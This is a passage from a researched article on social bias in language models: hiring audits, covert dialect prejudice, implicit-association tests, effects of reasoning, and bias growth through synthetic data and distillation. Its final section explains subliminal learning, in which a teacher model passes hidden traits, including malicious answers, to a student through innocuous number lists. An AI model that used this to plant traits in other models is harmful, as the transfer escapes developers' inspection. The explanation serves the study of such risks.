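| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names by almost exactly as much as the employers did. All 13 later models either favoured Black names or showed no clear racial difference. Most of them also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

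Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they didn't test this, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was their only model from 2023. If they are right, developers can easily change a bias but sometimes overcorrect it. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, which is larger than the average gap against Black names among human employers.

The average difference can also be small when many decisions depend on a name. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most of them cancelled out in the average, but that doesn't help an applicant who was rejected because of a name.

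Other audits from 2025 also found small or reversed differences. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* tested models' summaries of résumés and found almost no difference when the applicant's gender was changed. Changing race made a significant difference more often, in up to 16.76% of tests for one model, Mixtral 8x7B. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that adding realistic context to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent these gaps.

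But a model that favours women in one decision may favour men in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them. They also recommended paying women less, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar for a man.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a pay gap in the same direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

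Part of that gap came from wording, because the men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's words like "empathetic". When the team gave 300 résumés the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so newer ones may do better.

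The wording of the job advertisement also affects how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models whose parameters anyone can download. Advertisements that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered the models' scores for women, and language that subtly signalled who would fit in lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The models were usually told the candidate's group outright, and this label was the main cause of the differences. That may be one reason the results differ from those of audits that used only names.

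Developers also test their own models. Anthropic checks its Claude models for political even-handedness and uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text doesn't contain the answer to a question. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI changed only the user's name in requests to ChatGPT. The company reported in 2024 that fewer than 1% of the resulting differences reflected a harmful stereotype, as judged by another of its models. None of these tests measures whom a model would hire or what it would pay them.

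### Two conditions for correcting a model

The argument that biased models are easier to correct than biased people holds only if someone has access to the model and a reason to look for bias, and if their test detects the bias that affects real decisions.

Outside researchers can rarely inspect the models. Obermeyer and colleagues note that companies usually keep large-scale algorithms secret, which leaves researchers guessing at the causes of any disparity they find. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store their training data and every part of their models for inspection. They warn that discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now without such safeguards. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument doesn't cover systems that retrain constantly without saving old versions. An employer that rents a language model may have a similar problem if the supplier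 withdraws it, because nobody can then rerun a rejected applicant's case.

Companies may also avoid checking their models for bias, because a plaintiff could use what they find as evidence against them. Correcting the bias may also conflict with a company's goals. In the health-care study, the patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the illness model. An insurer that mainly wants to target expensive patients therefore has a reason to keep the biased cost model. Mullainathan called for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that the necessary regulation did not exist.

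Even a willing auditor can use the wrong test. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (2026) that measuring the effect of race alone misses unjustified differences in decisions that never use race, as in the health-care score. They propose checking whether similarly qualified people in different groups get different results. An audit that pools all of a vendor's customers may also miss disparities at individual employers. A language model may pass a test because alignment training taught it to avoid openly prejudiced answers, even though associations it learned in pretraining still influence its other decisions.

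## Does alignment training remove bias or hide it?

Before today's assistants existed, research on word embeddings raised the question of whether a correction removes a bias or only hides it. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the gender component from the embeddings, and by their own measure this removed the bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the gender pattern remained.

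### Why removing one direction is not enough

Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the gender bias of a word as

w · (he − she)

where each term is a word's list of numbers. The result is positive for words that lean towards "he" and negative for words that lean towards "she". Their method sets it to zero for every word that doesn't refer to a gender by definition, as "mother" does. But a real embedding has hundreds of numbers for each word, and stereotypes affect many of them.

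Suppose each word is represented by only three numbers. One records gender, and the other two record how often the word appears in texts about care and in texts about machines.

| Word | Gender | Care | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| receptionist | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| engineer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Before the correction, "nurse" is ten times as far from "engineer" as from "receptionist". The correction replaces the gender numbers with zeros, but "nurse" is still seven times as far from "engineer". A program that has learned that "nurse" usually describes a woman can still guess the same about "receptionist", because the two words remain close together.

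Gonen and Goldberg tested this on the 500 most male and 500 most female words. They had a program sort the words into two groups without any information about gender. The groups matched the words' original gender 99.9% of the time before the correction and 92.5% after it. A classifier trained on the gender of 1,000 words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 98% accuracy before the correction and 89% after it. A second correction method, which tries to confine gender to a single number during training so that users can drop it, had similar results.

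Some of this grouping is harmless, since "nurse" and "caregiver" have related meanings whoever does the work. A later system also may not use gender, even if it can be recovered from the numbers. But Gonen and Goldberg worry that a résumé classifier could learn from biased hiring records to mark down one stereotypically female word, and then mark down its neighbours too.

Alignment training has a similar weakness. It mostly targets bias that raters and developers can see, such as openly prejudiced statements about a group.

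### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested models on African American English without mentioning race. They took 2,019 tweets in the dialect and translated each into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They got similar results with unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

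The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' strongest associations with African American English were more negative than the words people had chosen for African Americans in any of those studies. But when the prompt explicitly named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives.

To see what human feedback changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

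| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Quotes African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

As Hofmann and colleagues say, feedback training widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, but it does so by improving the overt ones. Only that improvement was statistically significant, and the covert stereotypes did not clearly improve or worsen. The comparison also covers just two models, which may differ in more than feedback training.

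Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If so, alignment training missed this bias more than it hid it.

African American English also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. When the only evidence in a criminal trial was a single text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are evidence that the bias can affect decisions, but they don't measure how much it would affect real ones.

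Further tests with Appalachian English and with text containing errors indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the results. Larger models understood African American English better but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers.

People associate African American English and standard American English with different races and different levels of social prestige, so comparing the two can't show which matters. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji at Dalhousie University therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. A penalty for race should affect both Nigerian varieties, while a penalty for low prestige should mainly affect Pidgin. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning and had ten open-weight models judge the writers as possible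 tenants, neighbours and roommates. Across more than half a million judgements, they found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Dialect prejudice is therefore probably not limited to the older models that Hofmann and colleagues tested.

### Word associations and forced choices

Indirect questions can also reveal bias when they name the group instead of hinting at it through dialect. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests and found almost no bias. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

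They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair social groups with other concepts. The model gets a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and must write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. The score is

(share of home words given to Julia) + (share of work words given to Ben) − 1

If Julia gets six of the seven home words and Ben gets five of the seven work words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.57. An even split gives 0, and a completely stereotyped one gives 1.

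Bai and colleagues tested eight aligned models and found bias in 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

In a second test, the models had to make decisions. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. Again, 19 of the 21 stereotypes influenced the choices, though not always against the disadvantaged group. For instance, the models favoured gay candidates.

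Forced choices like these can exaggerate a weak association, for the same reason that the most accurate labeller in the earlier example calls every nurse a woman. The tests therefore measure the direction of an association more reliably than its strength.

GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. It still agreed less often that female students should study science (91%) than the humanities (100%). Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback may partly explain why the type of question mattered, because raters usually compare two answers, but they did not test this.

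Comparing answers can also reveal a bias simply because it is more sensitive than scoring them separately. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) examined the advice that speech models gave to people with different accents. When a language model judged each answer separately for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, accent made no significant difference overall. Most answers scored 3, so a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed. When the judge compared answers in pairs, those given to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. These answers were less helpful but no less polite (88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties), so a check for rude or condescending replies would have missed the bias.

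### What reasoning tokens can measure

People taking the Implicit Association Test are usually slower when they have to pair concepts against a stereotype. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for an equivalent in models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", gave it a name and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in its reasoning. Then they reversed the instruction. In one example, a model used 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

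Lee and Lai ran ten tests of this kind on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens when the instruction went against the usual association in nine of the ten, and 53% more on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in eight, with smaller differences. Two smaller open models mostly showed the same pattern.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse on race and gender, using more tokens when the instruction fitted the stereotype. It also refused 21% of the tasks, and 84% of those refusals came when the instruction fitted the stereotype. o3-mini refused 6%, and 85% of its refusals came when the instruction defied the stereotype. Its safeguards therefore mostly blocked requests such as pairing Black people with pleasant words, which is presumably the opposite of what its developers wanted.

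Lee and Lai think safety training probably caused Claude's reversal. Claude often recognised the test and mentioned "IAT" 1,672 times in its reasoning. But most of these mentions came when the instruction went against the stereotype, and its reasoning was shorter in those cases, so recognition alone doesn't explain the pattern.

These counts are good evidence that models do more computation when a task contradicts a learned association. They can't show that a model makes biased decisions, because the instructions dictated the answers. All five models, including Claude, also used more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, which isn't prejudice. And a model needs to have learned a stereotype to recognise it, so even a model that never acted on the stereotype would probably show some difference.

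It is also unclear what the extra tokens are for. They might reflect resistance to the instruction or just a check that an unusual request has been understood. OpenAI does not release o3-mini's reasoning, and Lee and Lai found that the other models' reasoning did not readily explain the differences.

### Whether reasoning reduces bias

If models have an association but also a rule against acting on it, reasoning before answering might help them apply the rule. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, using the word association test and 15 of the stereotypes from Bai and colleagues.

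| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in a single model. For GPT they had to compare two models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they prompted it to think step by step.

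The effect was strongest for well-known stereotypes, such as the one linking Black people with guilt. It was weakest for skin tone and weight, where words like "dark" and "thin" have many meanings unrelated to people.

Apsel and Jones also tested associations unrelated to social groups. The word "cause" is neutral, but it often appears near unpleasant words such as "damage", while "restore" appears near pleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any of the models. This suggests that reasoning weakens learned associations only where alignment training has taught the model what to avoid.

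A study of medical decisions seems to contradict this. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for associations on 24 medical topics, for example whether they linked "non-compliant" with Black or white patients. The average score was 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.32 for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which Jia and colleagues describe as no significant reduction. They also found that the reasoning sometimes justified a biased choice, for example by stating that a group of patients had been less compliant in the past.

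The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A drop from 0.47 to 0.32 is about a third, which is smaller than the drops for GPT and Claude but larger than those for Gemini and Llama. It would be far beyond chance if each of the roughly 1,200 answers per model counted separately, but it might not be statistically significant if the test compared averages for 24 very different topics. Together, the studies suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the developer, probably because developers align their models differently.

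Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning may lower the score on this test without making a model fairer elsewhere. Reasoning also gives a model time to recognise a well-known psychological test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

### When correcting one bias worsens another

Alignment training that targets one bias can also affect others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models to reduce gender bias, then tested them for bias on other traits. They used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has two versions of each question. One question describes a couple who must choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and asks which teacher is good. The first version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. The second version adds the missing information.

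The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. All the training pairs were about gender. Averaged over both versions of the questions, accuracy improved for every trait in every model. But on questions about physical appearance, all three models got worse when the text didn't contain the answer.

| Model | Accuracy without enough information, before and after | Accuracy with enough information, before and after |
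|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8%, 77.8% | 47.3%, 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6%, 43.3% | 68.0%, 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1%, 85.7% | 66.9%, 75.6% |

Llama also got 5.6 points worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 points worse on those about disability. A developer who looked only at the overall averages would have missed all of these declines.

The training may have made the models more willing to name someone, which helps when the text contains the answer and hurts when it doesn't. That can't be the full explanation, because accuracy on ambiguous questions about race and age rose. The measure counts every wrong answer equally, so it doesn't show whether the new errors followed stereotypes. Because Paraschou and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same benchmark, some of the changes may come from practice with its format.

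Similar side effects are common in simpler classifiers. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhenpeng Chen and others in which improving fairness for one trait reduced fairness for other traits in 57.5% of cases on average.

### Whether associations change decisions

How much this matters depends on whether a model that pairs "Julia" with "wedding" also treats women differently when it makes decisions. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 does. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high when the association score was one point higher. If the chance of such a decision was 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

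But Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in the same prompt. GPT-4 had already written its word pairs when it made the decision, so it may have chosen an answer consistent with them. The decisions also used much the same concepts as the word lists, and the researchers acknowledge that this similarity may limit how well the result applies to real use.

Jia and colleagues also report that stronger associations predicted discriminatory medical choices, but their figures don't support this. The odds ratio was below 1 in the categories they describe, which means that stronger associations went with lower odds of a discriminatory choice. For gender it was 0.055, so if the chance of one was 50% at an association score of 0, it would be only 5% at a score of 1. Jia and colleagues suggest that strong stereotypes trigger safety filters while weaker ones get past them, but a mistake in coding one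 of the variables would produce the same pattern.

Their averages also show that an association score can be a poor guide to decisions. For socioeconomic status, the average association was strong, at 0.56, but only about 56% of decisions followed the stereotype, where 50% would mean no bias. For religion, the association was weak, at 0.18, but about 70% did. An auditor who used association scores to decide where to look for discrimination would have checked socioeconomic status before religion, even though decisions about religion were more biased.

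This doesn't mean the decisions were fair, since about 66% of all the medical decisions followed a stereotype. In a smaller check with real, de-identified hospital records, changing a patient's demographic label also shifted GPT-4o's recommendations. These results measure decisions directly, so they are more informative than any association score.

Although the associations were hidden, instructions could also reduce them. Telling GPT-4o to be fair and impartial lowered its average association score by 0.26. A similar instruction lowered a DeepSeek model's score on patient race from 0.95 to 0.05, although the average effect across topics was uncertain.

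The bias is hidden in the sense that developers' usual tests miss it, but the word "hidden" can misleadingly suggest that alignment training concealed it. Training seems to have left dialect prejudice largely unchanged, and the models in the association tests readily wrote stereotyped pairs when asked for them indirectly.

Some evidence suggests that alignment can make covert bias worse. Paraschou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Lihao Sun and others compared aligned and unaligned versions of Llama 3 70B. In ambiguous contexts, the aligned version often did not represent race in its early layers, which probably kept its safeguards from activating. This result comes from one model, however, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant increase in covert stereotypes over GPT-3.

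These results are compatible with the hiring audits that found small or reversed gaps. Gao and colleagues signalled race through names and asked the model for a yes or no on one applicant at a time. Alignment training probably covered obvious signals like names, and Bai and colleagues found less bias in GPT-4 when it judged one person at a time. An employer that asks a model to rank applicants against each other, or to assess them from their own writing or speech, is using it in conditions where these studies found more bias.

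## Does bias grow when models learn from models?

A bias that alignment training misses can outlast the model that has it, because developers now train many new models on text that older models wrote. Some of this happens by accident, when people publish model-written text online and developers later collect it along with other text for pretraining. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google's researchers worried early on that their machine translation system would learn from its own output, so they began to watermark its translations.

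Developers also deliberately train models on each other. In distillation, they train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually to get a smaller model that costs less to run. They also use models to write instruction data, filter pretraining text and judge which of two answers is better. Unlike the loops in policing and lending, none of this requires a decision about a real person.

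### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose a dataset contains 100 biographies of engineers, and one of them is about someone from a small ethnic group. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new biographies, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that the new set contains nobody from the group is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. If that happens, no later model can bring the group back, because none of the later training data mentions it. After five rounds, the chance that the group has vanished is about 73%. A group that started with ten biographies has less than a 5% chance of vanishing over the same five rounds.

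In this example, the group's share changes by chance, not because the model is prejudiced. If a developer ran the process many times, the group's average share across runs would stay at 1%, because gains in some runs would offset losses in others. But a developer usually runs it once, and if that run continues long enough, the group has a 99% chance of vanishing. Real datasets are much larger, so a whole ethnic group is unlikely to disappear. Rare combinations, such as women from that group in a mostly male job, are more at risk.

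Most chatbots also sharpen their probabilities, which reduces small groups' share of the output even in an unlimited dataset. Suppose a single word determines which group a biography is about, and 10% of biographies are about the smaller group. At a temperature of 0.9, which sharpens the probabilities only slightly, the smaller group's share falls to 8.0% after one round and 2.4% after five.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this loss of unlikely content in 2023 and called it model collapse. In 2024, Yanzhu Guo and colleagues found that text became less varied in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning as successive models were trained on the output of earlier ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats bias amplification as a separate risk of synthetic data, because models produce too much of whatever is most common and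 the effect compounds with each round of training.

In 2024, Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot studied fairness over many generations of models. They found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities could all decline, even when the first dataset was unbiased. Choosing a representative mix of training examples in each round counteracted some of the damage.

Keeping enough human data in the training set can also prevent or limit collapse, according to two 2024 studies cited by Proskurina and colleagues, one led by Matthias Gerstgrasser and the other by Joshua Kazdan. In the example above, the group could never vanish if every later dataset still included the original 100 biographies. The human data would also preserve any bias they contained, so keeping them prevents bias from growing but does not reduce it.

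### How much human data is enough

Taori and Hashimoto calculated how far bias can grow when each round adds both human and model-labelled data. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and developers add both to the dataset and retrain. Suppose that a newly trained model is never more than δ more biased than its training data. Then, however many rounds pass, the model's average bias never differs from that of the human labels by more than

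(m + k) / m · δ

The limit is the point at which the two kinds of new data balance. If the dataset is B points more biased than the human labels, the model's labels are B + δ points more biased. The dataset therefore stops changing when

B = k (B + δ) / (m + k)

which gives B = kδ / m. The model adds another δ of its own, which brings the total to the figure above.

Suppose δ is 2 percentage points. If the model labels half of the new data, its bias can exceed the human level by at most 4 points. The limit rises to 10 points if the model labels 80% of the data and to 40 points if it labels 95%, and there is no limit if it labels all of it.

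The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. It is close to zero for a model that samples in proportion to its data, so that model's bias barely grows, but it is large for a model that always gives the majority answer. In the earlier example with two nurses for every doctor, a model that always gives the majority answer labels every picture "nurse". Suppose the dataset starts with 1,000 pictures, and each round adds 500 labelled by people and 500 labelled by the model. The share of nurses in the data rises from 67% to 75% after one round, 78% after two and 79% after three, and approaches 83% with further rounds.

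Taori and Hashimoto's experiments fit this pattern. Bias stayed stable when they trained image classifiers on an unbalanced set of labels, but grew considerably on imSitu, the photographs in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification. When language models continued toxic prompts, their output became more toxic and repetitive over time, but much less so when they sampled words than when they searched for the most probable continuation. Taori and Hashimoto also made that search more stable by overfitting the model to its training data. Classifiers that fit their data perfectly tend to reproduce its proportions when they are unsure, even though they always pick the top answer.

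The theory assumes that people keep labelling as they did before the model existed. If they start accepting the model's suggestions, their labels belong in k rather than m. It also assumes that the mix stays constant, but the share of model-written text online may keep rising, and developers often can't tell which text models wrote. The bound applies to the average outcome, so it doesn't rule out losing a rare group by chance.

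### Testing "fairness collapse"

Proskurina and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which every new dataset contained text from the latest model and developers discarded the earlier data. They call the resulting growth in bias "fairness collapse". They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model mentioned earlier, on 27,752 human biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers for each of the 28 occupations. They then ran five rounds of training on biographies the model had written.

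The model wrote the biographies in two ways. In the seeded runs, it received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, on average about half of the text. In the few-shot runs, it saw three human biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one. The researchers also varied which model they trained each round. In the recursive runs, they kept training the same model. In the iterative runs, they returned to the starting model each round and trained it on text from the previous round's model.

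To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose between a person's real occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The table shows the combined equal-opportunity gap, in percentage points, after each round. Round 0 is the training on human text. The last column is the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 42.1 on it after round 0.

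| Training data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, recursive | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Seeded, iterative | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Few-shot, iterative | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6 |

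The last row is the most useful comparison. Repeated training on human biographies never raised the gap above its starting level, but the gap was above that level in all 20 measurements after training on synthetic text. The synthetic text, rather than repeated training on biographies, therefore seems to have caused the increase.

In the seeded recursive runs, some of the model's existing associations grew much stronger. After round 0, it recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male ones, and by round 5 the gap was 43 points. It was mistaking many more of the men for physicians, because that was the only other option for nurses. For attorneys, a gap of 21 points in favour of men grew to 49. But the gap for people who work as models changed from 21 points in favour of women to 24 in favour of men in a single round, so some of the changes were probably noise.

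In the seeded runs, the model seems to have changed how it described women and men. It is unlikely that either group simply disappeared from the data, because the human-written openings probably revealed many people's gender. For example, one human biography described a dietitian who had studied in Italy, taught Pilates and had four children. In later rounds, the model replaced these details with generic hospital posts and invented qualifications.

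Proskurina and colleagues claim that bias grows before other signs of damage appear. They point out that in the seeded recursive runs the gap grew while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model can usually predict its own writing easily. Perplexity also improved in the runs with only human text, so it is a poor indicator of whether the model was still undamaged.

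The MMLU scores partly support the claim. After the first seeded recursive round, the gap had grown by 2.7 points and the MMLU score had hardly changed. In the first round of the seeded iterative runs, the gap grew by 4.3 points with no loss on MMLU. But the largest increase in the seeded recursive runs came in round 4, when the MMLU score had dropped from 42.1 to 33.8. A developer who ran a general knowledge test each round would have noticed that something was wrong.

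That drop is not good evidence of model collapse either, because the model trained only on human text had fallen almost as far, to 34.6, after the same number of rounds. Training a small model repeatedly on nothing but biographies seems to make it lose other knowledge, whether people or models wrote them. It is more accurate to say that synthetic text increased the gap without doing much additional damage to general knowledge, at least in the seeded runs.

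In the few-shot recursive runs, the gap peaked at 18.8 in round 2 and then returned almost to its starting level. This probably doesn't mean the model recovered, because its final MMLU score was no better than guessing among four options and its accuracy on occupations had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that makes more mistakes about everyone can have a smaller gap between groups. The average also hides changes in individual occupations. The gap almost disappeared for attorneys, but it grew from 9 to 29 points for nurses and from 5 to 32 for personal trainers.

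The experiment shows that this kind of growth is possible in one very small model, and the human-only runs are convincing evidence that synthetic text can cause it. It doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a model hundreds of times bigger, which may learn the proportions in its data more accurately. Developers also rarely train on unfiltered output from a single model or discard all their earlier data. The experiment covered only gender, in English. The gap in some runs rose or fell by 3 or 4 points between rounds, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

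### What a student inherits from its teacher

Distillation usually happens once rather than over many rounds, so the main concern is whether the student model copies the teacher's bias and whether it adds its own.

Suppose a teacher model grades essays. On average it gives essays in a minority dialect 5 points less than they deserve, and it also makes random errors in both directions. A student model trained on enough of these grades averages out the random errors and may grade more accurately than its teacher. But it also learns the 5-point penalty, and training on more grades makes it reproduce that penalty more precisely. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove for one family of statistical models that if the teacher has a systematic error, the error of a student that matches its outputs stays above some minimum however much data the student gets.

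Yamamoto and Wainwright propose using the teacher to estimate what the student still gets wrong on data with real labels, instead of having the student copy the teacher. Suppose a teacher smooths its predictions too much and picks up only 60% of any real difference. A student that copies it will also learn only 60%. If the teacher instead estimates the student's remaining error each round and the student corrects for it, the student misses 40% of the difference after the first round, 16% after the second and about 6% after the third. The method worked better than copying in simulations and on photographs, but Yamamoto and Wainwright studied statistical error and did not test social bias. The method also works only if the real labels are fair.

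Correcting a bias in a teacher model may not correct it in the student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for making models rely less on misleading correlations, such as judging an object by its background. Distillation did not consistently preserve the improvement, and many students relied on such correlations more than their teachers did. The improvement carried over best when teacher and student were of similar size, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct one large model and distil smaller ones from it. Starting the student from the teacher's parameters helped, as did adding more varied training data.

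In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest two reasons why a student may behave worse than its teacher even when it performs just as well. Distillation data contain few examples of sensitive situations, and a smaller model has less capacity, which it tends to use for common patterns. They add that distillation can change social bias in ways that standard performance scores don't detect. Their experiments covered truthfulness and ethical judgement in models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, so they don't show how often distillation affects social bias. The explanation is still plausible because rare cases disappear for a similar reason in the earlier example.

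### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a preference that nobody can see in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version of the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard answers containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy, called the student, never sees the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

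The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model's output for an input x is w·x, where w is its list of weights. Teacher and student both start with w, and the preference changes the teacher's weights to w + u. On any input, their outputs then differ by u·x. Training the student to match the teacher changes its weights by

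η (u·x) x

where η sets the size of the step. To find out whether this moves the student towards the preference, multiply the change by u. The result is η (u·x)², which can't be negative because it contains a square. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's preference on every input, however unrelated, unless the preference makes no difference to the teacher's output there.

If the student starts with different weights v, the difference in outputs is (w + u − v)·x, and the result is η ((w + u − v)·x)(u·x). This can be positive or negative, so the changes may cancel out. Language models are far more complicated, but the same reasoning applies approximately when the changes are small.

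In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how such small changes add up. For each list of numbers, they calculated a "preference gap", which is how much more likely the teacher was to produce the list with the biased instruction than with neutral ones, on a logarithmic scale. The gap can be positive or negative for a single list, but its average is always positive if the instruction affects the teacher's numbers at all.

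Suppose that loving owls makes the teacher choose an odd number 52% of the time instead of 50%. The average preference gap is only 0.0008 per number, far too small for anyone to notice in a single list. But over 25,800 lists of ten numbers, it adds up to about 206, ten times the random variation. The whole dataset therefore contains very strong evidence of the instruction, and training can pick it up.

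Liu and colleagues found much the same in real models. The preference gap of a single example correlated only weakly with how that example changed the student (0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 training steps, the average gap in a set of examples correlated much more strongly with the student's total change (0.77 to 0.85). The researchers then penalised the student during training whenever it moved too far towards the trait. In a test where the teacher passed on malicious answers, this cut the student's rate of such answers from about 30% to 6%. To use this method, a developer must already know which trait to look for.

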